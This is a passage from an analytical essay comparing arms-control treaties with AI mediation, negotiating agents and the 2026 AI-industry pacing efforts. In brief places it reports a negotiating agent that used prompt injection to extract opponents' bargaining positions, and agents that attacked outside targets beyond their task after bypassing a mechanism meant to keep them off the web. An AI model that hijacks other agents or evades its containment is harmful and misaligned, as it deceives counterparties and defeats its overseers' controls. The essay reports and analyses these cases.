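Some of the competition had moved to cruisers, but total effort probably fell. At 10,000 tons each, the 35 cruisers would have weighed about as much as ten of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, and Britain would have built some of them anyway to protect its trade. The United States could have kept up but didn't want to pay. The NSA's history estimates that the real ratio between the British, American and Japanese navies shifted to almost 5 to 4 to 3.

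The London treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. According to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States and Britain could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500, and each of the three could have 52,700 tons of submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the system, which expired at the end of 1936. Apart from two British ships that the original treaty permitted, the three largest navies had started no new battleships for almost 15 years. The other powers had been able to agree on limits and monitor compliance, but when Japan left, their only response was to start building again.

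### SALT I and the warheads it left out

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning underground silos and submarine launch tubes. The Treaty Archive gives the limits as 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine launchers for the United States, and 1,618 and 740 for the Soviet Union. Both countries could add some submarine launchers if they removed older ones.

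Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which the agreement called "national technical means". The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's methods, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed partly because it required inspections, which the Soviets refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either.

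*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that missile talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 because the missiles had become easier to recognise. This is a better explanation than the arrival of spy satellites, which Coe and Vaynman credit. Corona satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so satellites alone cannot explain the different outcomes. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and weapons. By the early 1970s their space rockets were larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while most of their long-range missiles stood in silos. The negotiators also switched from counting missiles to counting launchers. The Soviets had another reason to refuse in 1964, since a freeze would have kept them far behind.

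A satellite could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The agreement did not limit multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, the United States had developed them five years before the Soviet Union. By the late 1970s it had 550 land-based missiles with three such warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. Together these missiles could carry about 6,600 warheads but used only about 60 per cent of the launchers the agreement allowed. The Soviet Union also adopted multiple warheads, and eventually had 308 heavy missiles that could carry up to ten each.

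The freeze did restrain launchers. Soviet land-based missiles had grown from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, and the Soviets were adding some 200 a year, according to Russian Life (2007). The United States had added none since 1967, so it gave up little by agreeing to a freeze that stopped the Soviet build-up, and it could still add warheads. This fits Maurer's argument in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to make war less likely.

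The competition in offensive missiles moved from launchers to warheads. This shift began before the agreement, when the United States was already testing multiple warheads, and the agreement did nothing to stop it. The two countries kept to the launcher limits after the agreement's five years ran out, until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lasted longer, from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. It limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. Satellites could watch the large radars that such defences needed, and weak defences gave each side less reason to add warheads to overwhelm them.

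### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the 1970s and 1980s, the superpowers deployed new missiles that could reach targets in or from Europe but not cross an ocean. They were small, and trucks could move them at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks on banning them, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, believing that the Americans wanted to study Soviet weapons for their strengths and weaknesses.

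When a treaty began to look possible, the Americans noticed that their proposal would let Soviet inspectors ask to see plants working on stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

The negotiators settled on visits to a list of declared sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was the same as that of the banned SS-20. Opening every container that left the factory would have revealed the permitted missile's design, so the Americans developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the container, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart. The scanner was supposed to settle one agreed question and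 reveal nothing else, like the confidential AI auditor that Forethought describes. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised some divisions were. The politicians concluded that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and overruled him. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed stricter inspections than the Americans wanted.

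Coe and Vaynman treat the two rounds of talks as a test of their theory, because negotiators reached a deal once inspections seemed safer. But Gorbachev came to power between the rounds and wanted to spend less on the arms race, which could also explain the deal. The scanner made a deal easier to check, but that alone might not have persuaded an earlier Soviet government.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. This was a real reduction, because the Soviets were still deploying SS-20s in the 1980s. The treaty covered only missiles launched from land, so both countries could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. They could also reuse the nuclear material from the warheads. But their total nuclear arsenals shrank in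 the following years, mainly because the Cold War ended, so the money and effort they saved did not simply go into other nuclear weapons.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, from the ground in the late 2000s. The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, partly because China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles in the banned range.

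The INF Treaty's ban lasted about 31 years, but the United States took several years to raise Russia's breach and left five years after publicly accusing Russia. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington often tolerates violations to protect the negotiating process. Here the American government did complain, sanction companies involved and begin research on its own missile, but it could not make Russia comply. The treaty greatly improved monitoring for 13 years, but it did not create a penalty that would still work 20 years later.

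### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but also developed weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He said one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months of wartime production. These figures come from a defector and are hard to check, but the programme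 was undoubtedly very large.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the scale of the weapons programme became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Detection therefore took about 14 years, counting from the treaty's start to the defection.

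Inspection would have been difficult even if both sides had wanted it. Vaynman and Volpe assess a technology by how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and by how many other activities depend on it. Biotechnology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and many other activities depend on it. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors have to look closely, but they may then learn commercial and military secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

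This remained a problem in 1991, when American officials had just learned of the Soviet programme, an enormous breach of the treaty. Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which found that the United States still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly because letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories could have exposed its own research on defences against biological weapons.

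There is little evidence that the convention caused the Soviet expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and some of its scientists were urging the government to exploit new discoveries in genetics. But a ban that only one side obeys can make cheating more attractive, because the cheat gets a weapon its rival doesn't have. The United States had ended its weapons programme in 1969, so the Soviets could expect to be far ahead. In this case, better negotiation without better monitoring or enforcement produced a treaty that the Soviet Union used as cover while the United States complied.

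### Did countries sign only what they were ready to give up?

Treaties look more effective than they are if governments limit only the weapons they no longer want. The United States had already renounced everything it gave up under the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain scrapped 20 capital ships under the Washington treaty, but the navy minister later told Parliament that none had been in full commission during the talks (Hansard, 1926). Keeping such a ship in reserve cost about £100,000 a year, so scrapping all 20 would have saved at most about £2 million a year. A single new battleship cost more than £7 million, so Britain saved more by not building new ones.

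Governments might have cancelled many of those new ships without a treaty. The U.S. Navy says voters in several of the countries that signed were already objecting to military spending. But a country can cut spending more safely if it knows its rivals will do the same. Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan was the weakest builder of the three and would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. So the treaty may have helped governments make cuts they already wanted but considered too risky to make alone, as in a stag hunt.

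One way to allow for selection is to study failures too. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, including many that countries never managed to limit. Five became both widely used and hard to distinguish from their civilian versions: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and, after 1970, space technology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement they found in this group.

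Anti-satellite weapons show that two sides can both want a deal and still fail to reach one. Both superpowers saw that an arms race in space could make war more likely, and they tried to limit these weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian.

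Worsening relations after 1979 probably contributed to these failures. Vaynman and Volpe also had to use their own judgment to classify each technology, and they placed only two, long-range rockets and early space technology, in the category that should be easiest to limit. Their comparison is therefore better evidence that some weapons are very hard to inspect than that countries will agree to limits once inspection becomes easy.

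## AI mediators and negotiators: agreement within a side and between sides

Inspectors can help rivals keep an agreement, but someone first has to find terms they will all accept. Several research teams have tested whether AI can find such terms. Most participants were strangers discussing public policy, charities or invented disputes, so the tests are better evidence about groups that want to agree than about rivals that fear each other.

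### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The mediator worked with small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

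Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. The members choose one and criticise it in private, and the system writes revised versions for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

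*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, explains that it counts rankings because adding up how strongly people feel could reward those who exaggerate. Rankings reduce the temptation to exaggerate, but people can still give false opinions.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by having one member of each of 75 groups mediate. These members received some training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional.

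The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly the effect of one person switching to the majority in one of every five discussions. Among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change. However, groups converged similarly when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

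In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit, which were more entrenched, did not change. Nobody in any of these discussions had to give anything up, because endorsing a statement did not commit them to anything.

### Later trials of AI mediation

Later experiments have been less encouraging about whether AI improves a group's decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five people to choose a host city for a sporting event. With all the facts, one city scored 6 points and the next best scored 2. But each person had only some of the facts, which made the weaker city look better, so a group could identify the best city only by pooling what its members knew.

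Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or the language model GPT-4o, that encouraged everyone to contribute and kept a list of pros and cons. The AI drew more information out of the least active members. But neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice, because the groups still didn't share enough information. Getting rivals to pool what they know would be harder, since they have reasons to hide information and these participants had none.

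Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first-round discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator and often said that it included everyone, but they did not share the conversation more equally than before.

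The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Groups that used one of the facilitators gave a women's charity 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator did. Transcripts suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a shift of that size matters a great deal for rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain, the United States and Japan 1,365,000 tons of capital ships between them, and 5.5 per cent of that is about 75,000 tons, which is more than the 52,500 tons Japan and the United States had argued over.

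AI may be more useful when people are angry. Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI mediators with novice human ones in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. The AI mediators were significantly better at reducing negative emotion. They also suggested more trade-offs, in which each side gives way on what it cares about less. The evidence that this helped people find better deals was only marginally significant.

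The trial closest to a real conflict took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report that more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced joint statements with the help of language models. At least 84 per cent of each side supported the statements, which included demands to world leaders. This shows that AI can help people on opposite sides of a war write joint statements, but these participants already worked for peace, and none of them could order a ceasefire.

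Most of these trials used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what current systems could do, especially at keeping track of scattered facts. A stronger model would still not solve the problem of a party that lies or breaks its word.

### AI agents that bargain

A negotiating agent works for one party, unlike a mediator, which tries to help everyone. Researchers have tested negotiating agents against each other since 2010 in an annual contest that has attracted more than 850 participants, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026). In one of the contest's leagues, agents try to make a profit by negotiating for raw materials and selling finished goods.

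Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of language models in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals. Agents with forceful instructions got better terms when they reached a deal, but created less value for the two sides together.

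The agent that won the best terms for itself did so partly by cheating. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed for terms close to the worst they would accept. The United States used codebreaking to do the same to Japan in 1921, but that took months of work. The other agents rated the experience very poorly, which lowered the cheating agent's score because the contest also rewarded good relations.

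The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully before each negotiation, had safeguards to keep its plans secret, and reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. This suggests that an agent can protect its plans and still reach agreement, at least against the attacks that contestants thought of. A government would have to expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service, and it could lose much more than someone negotiating the price of a chair.

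In the contest, the game ended when two agents agreed, but rivals in a technology race who agree to hold back then face months or years of temptation to cheat. They may have no court to enforce the deal, and their leaders have to persuade generals, investors or voters to accept it. The trials are reasonable evidence that AI can find wording and trade-offs that people like, but none tested whether rivals would keep an agreement they had a reason to break.

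### Talk within teams and talk between teams

The people who used the Habermas Machine were not competing with another group. An AI company that used a similar tool on its own staff might agree sooner on how to beat a competitor, and a race could speed up if both companies did this. The tool could slow the race if they used it together.

*Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) describes an experiment that tested this distinction with ordinary conversation instead of AI. Two groups competed for a prize. They competed harder and earned less when members could talk within their own group, but competed less destructively and earned more when the two groups could talk to each other.

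In *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015), the three economists extended the experiment. Two groups of three people competed in 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 60 tokens and decided how many to spend on the contest. A group's strength was the smallest amount that any of its members spent, as in a project that can go no faster than its slowest part. A group with strength *a* beat a group with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each member of the winning group received another 60 tokens.

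If both groups are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning however much they spend, so they would do best to spend nothing and earn 30 tokens each on average. But if one group spends nothing, the other can win for certain by spending one token per person. When teammates can't talk, any equal level of spending from 0 to 15 tokens per person can be stable, because nobody wants to spend more than their least generous teammate. When they can talk, they can raise their spending together. If the rival group spends 8, they do best to spend about 14.

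The table shows the average results in tokens per person per round.

| Who could talk within their group | Spending | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither group** | 11.18 | 18.82 |
| **One group: the group that talked** | 13.99 | 22.71 |
| **One group: the silent group** | 11.30 | 12.01 |
| **Both groups** | 20.13 | 9.87 |

When each group talked among its own members, spending rose by 80 per cent and gains fell by almost half. Members coordinated better, wasting fewer tokens on spending above the level of their lowest-spending teammate. But they spent more than the 15 tokens that theory predicts for groups that coordinate perfectly. Cason and colleagues read the conversations and found that players often urged each other to win, which may explain part of the excess.

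In another version, players competed in silence for ten rounds and then voted on whether to open a chat for their own group, which required a unanimous vote. In the first vote, 65 of the 72 players wanted to talk, and in a second vote ten rounds later, 68 did. In theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, because talking never hurts a group whatever its rival does, yet both groups are worse off if both talk. In the experiment, groups facing a silent rival earned 22.71 if they talked and 18.82 if they didn't, while groups facing a talkative rival earned 9.87 if they talked and 12.01 if they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, so talking had no proven benefit for the group that did it, but groups earned clearly less when both talked than when neither did.

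*Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007), an earlier experiment with 408 students, also found that talk within teams raised effort and talk between teams lowered it. Two teams of three workers competed, and each worker chose an effort from 0 to 100. Each unit of effort earned the team 1.5, which its members shared equally, and the losing team paid the winners 90. An effort of *e* cost the worker *e*²/100, so one more unit cost about *e*/50.

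The best choice of effort depends on whose earnings a worker cares about:

- A selfish worker gains 0.5 from each extra unit through the team's earnings and 0.75 through a better chance of the prize. The total of 1.25 equals *e*/50 when effort is 62.5.
- A worker who cares about the whole team counts this gain three times, once for each member. The total of 3.75 is more than the cost even at the maximum effort of 100.
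- Two workers on opposing teams who care only about each other's earnings can ignore the prize, because one's gain is the other's loss. This leaves 0.5, and the best effort is 25.

These figures are benchmarks, not measured results, but they explain why the two kinds of talk have opposite effects. They also show that less competition is not always better, because effort in this experiment produced something useful. If all six workers chose 25, each would earn about 31, compared with 55 if they all chose 62.5, because each pair would ignore what its effort was worth to its teammates. In the token contest, however, any spending beyond what a group needed to win was waste.

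Groups may also be more competitive than individuals to begin with. In 2003, Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games that gave players reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups generally competed harder. A company or government that decides as a group may therefore be less willing to hold back than its members would be on their own.

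An AI race falls between these two experiments, because faster development brings useful products as well as danger. Better teamwork could also make a laboratory safer, since its defences may be only as good as their weakest part. But a laboratory chooses whether to spend the time a tool saves on safety or on speed, and if it fears its rival will choose speed, it has a reason to do the same.

### Businesses first, diplomats later

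The experiments suggest that it matters whether tools for use within a side arrive before tools for use between sides. Forethought forecasts that businesses will adopt coordination tools before diplomats do. It gives no figures, but some examples fit the forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. The Israeli and Palestinian trial, by contrast, involved civil society rather than governments.

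Early use by businesses isn't always a problem. Walmart's software makes deals with other companies, so it works between sides rather than within one. Forethought also sees everyday uses as good practice for high-stakes ones, because everyday uses need less security and let developers learn from mistakes. Tools that AI laboratories use only among their own staff are more worrying.

Forethought recommends starting early on the uses that the market will neglect. It also suggests building tools openly and testing them thoroughly so that governments come to trust them. It warns that some of these tools may need a lot of computing power, which would favour wealthy users.

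The contest with tokens suggests that the wide access 80,000 Hours hopes for would solve only part of the problem. When the members of only one group could talk among themselves, the silent group's gain fell from 18.82 to 12.01, so unequal access hurt those without it. But when both groups could talk internally, the average gain fell further, from about 17.4 to 9.87. Wide access to tools used within each side can therefore make a contest both fairer and more wasteful. To reduce the competition itself, the rivals would also need a way to talk to each other.

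To test how much the order matters, researchers could give some competing teams their own AI facilitators for ten rounds and then add a mediator between the teams, while other teams received the two tools in the opposite order. If both groups ended up equally restrained, late adoption by diplomats would matter less than Forethought fears. If the teams that started with their own facilitators stayed more aggressive, the delay in adding a mediator would have done lasting harm. Surveys could also record when AI companies and foreign ministries began using each kind of tool and what for.

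### Could building the tools hasten dangerous AI?

80,000 Hours describes two ways that even a tool meant for peace talks might bring dangerous AI closer. Work on the tool could bring knowledge, excitement and investment to AI in general. It could also directly improve dangerous abilities, since a system that forecasts well may also plan well, and planning is one of the abilities that could help AI escape human control.

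The charity's first reply is that these projects are tiny compared with the billions of dollars that companies already spend on AI. This is a good answer to the worry about investment. If donors add $10 million to a field that has $10 million, while the AI industry spends $100 billion, they double the funding for coordination tools and increase total spending on AI by only 0.01 per cent. But the comparison leaves out the effects of using the tools. A cheap facilitation tool that made every research team at a large laboratory 2 per cent more productive would speed up AI far more than the money spent on building it.

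80,000 Hours also recommends choosing projects that don't improve dangerous abilities. It considers fact-checking tools much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. This advice is sensible, but rivals in a race need more than agreed facts. The best agent in the negotiation contest studied its opponent's priorities, compared strategies and planned its moves. Those skills are close to the ones 80,000 Hours would rather not improve. Tools for checking compliance look like a better choice, because auditing depends more on detecting deception than on persuasion.

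The last reply is that some acceleration could be worth it if the tools make society much better at handling dangerous AI. For example, if each month of lost preparation raises the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, a tool that brings dangerous AI forward by two months has to lower that chance by more than one point in other ways. Nobody has measured either effect, so the reply doesn't show that any tool meets this condition.

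Forethought expects someone to build the tools anyway and wants careful developers to choose versions that are hard to misuse, such as open facilitation. But screening out malicious users would not prevent the kind of harm seen in the experiments on talk within teams, where the players who competed harder were using their chat as intended.

Experiments could resolve some of the disagreement. Developers could train one copy of a model to negotiate or forecast, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on tests of long-term planning. If the trained copy planned no better, there would be less reason to worry that this training produces dangerous abilities. A laboratory could also give a facilitation tool to some research teams months before others, then measure how much faster those teams worked and how much of the saved time they spent on safety. If the tool mostly sped up model development,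 it would fail 80,000 Hours' test, even if every team that used it made better decisions.

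## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said they would prefer to slow down if others did, just as players in a stag hunt prefer to cooperate if others do. Neither offered to go first until September, when Amodei did, at least in part.

### An essay and its replies

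On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

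He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

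The plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step was binding, and it applied only to Anthropic. The second step, the one that would slow a race between companies, was a proposal that Amodei said would need government support.

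The replies came the same day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment in the post. Hassabis agreed too. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed. It names one dissenter, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips that a slower race would need fewer of. Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

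By the end of the day, several rival companies had said they wanted restraint and two had promised to give outsiders access, but none had said how much it would slow down or for how long.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk and Huang signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

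- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

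None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, which probably explains how Huang could sign the accord less than three weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that many of the signatories were already doing some of what the accord covers. Governments have similarly signed treaties giving up weapons they no longer wanted. Deutscher adds that existing controls do not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

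Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may ease shareholder pressure for quick results, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

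### What the evaluators may see and publish

In Amodei's essay, the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In its first announcement, Anthropic offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. The detailed terms followed in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

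| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI lets in more organisations, but they work within an agreed scope. That sounds like less than the employee-like access Altman had called a great idea and promised to offer too.

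How much the redactions matter depends on what the evaluators are for. An evaluator who finds that a company skipped a safety test can report it without revealing trade secrets. But rivals deciding whether to hold back may most need to know how quickly a company's unreleased models are improving, which is among its most valuable secrets. Fudenberg and Koh recommended embedded evaluators so that rivals could learn of secret progress before a product appears. Every redaction or delay restores some of the lag in detection that the evaluators were supposed to remove.

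A report could avoid this problem by leaving out capabilities and stating only whether the company was within an agreed limit. The companies have not agreed on a limit, however, so the evaluators can check how carefully a company works but not whether it is keeping to a common speed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) doubts that embedded evaluators can check even that much. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who have the same skills as the staff around them, and perhaps a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

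The comparison with Enron is harsh, since an auditor's report is worth more when the company cannot veto it, and a company that removed its evaluators would have to explain why. But Karpf is right that the arrangement is vulnerable, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and could end it. Anthropic would be most tempted to do so when the evaluators had found something that ought to delay an important model.

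### From a promise to a proposed law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law on frontier AI with five elements. Three would make companies work more carefully by requiring them to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two govern speed. A speed limit would keep AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself, and companies would have to pace their progress in general. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

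The essay's five principles are not binding. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. Congress would have to act to bind anyone else. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses in January 2027, but that the White House might not welcome a bill.

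Amodei also acknowledged a problem with Anthropic's approach. The company tries to set an example that competitors will copy, which he calls a "race to the top", and the example has more influence if Anthropic is ahead. But staying ahead also speeds up the field. No company can avoid this trade-off alone, which is a reason to want a limit that applies to all AI companies.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

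On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. They saw the September exchange as collusion and argue that chief rivals had agreed their progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", so customers would get less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

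The lawsuit rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers who sued rely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

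The subscribers' strongest evidence is three statements. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between laboratories, or at least enable them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The subscribers argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

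Each statement also has a more innocent reading. Altman was talking about giving people confidence in OpenAI's safety, which does not require companies to move at the same speed. The weeks of joint work Lehane mentioned could have been about test methods. Four executives can share the opinion that the industry should slow down without making an agreement to do so, and a court would need evidence of an agreement.

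Speaking in public does not protect companies from antitrust law, however. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed coupon inserts for newspapers. On a call with investors, its chief executive had told its only rival the terms on which Valassis would stop cutting prices. The rival had not accepted, but the commission treated the offer itself as unlawful. An AI company's public offer to slow down if its rivals do has a similar form, although it concerns safety as well as competition.

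AI companies have good reason to fear an antitrust suit over a joint slowdown, even if they expect to win. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $5 less a month for a year, and 10 million people were paying for one. Those subscribers would have lost $600 million. If they sued and won, they could collect three times their losses, or $1.8 billion, and any one of the companies could have to pay all of it. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against even a useful conversation with competitors about safety.

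### A safety standard or a limit on output

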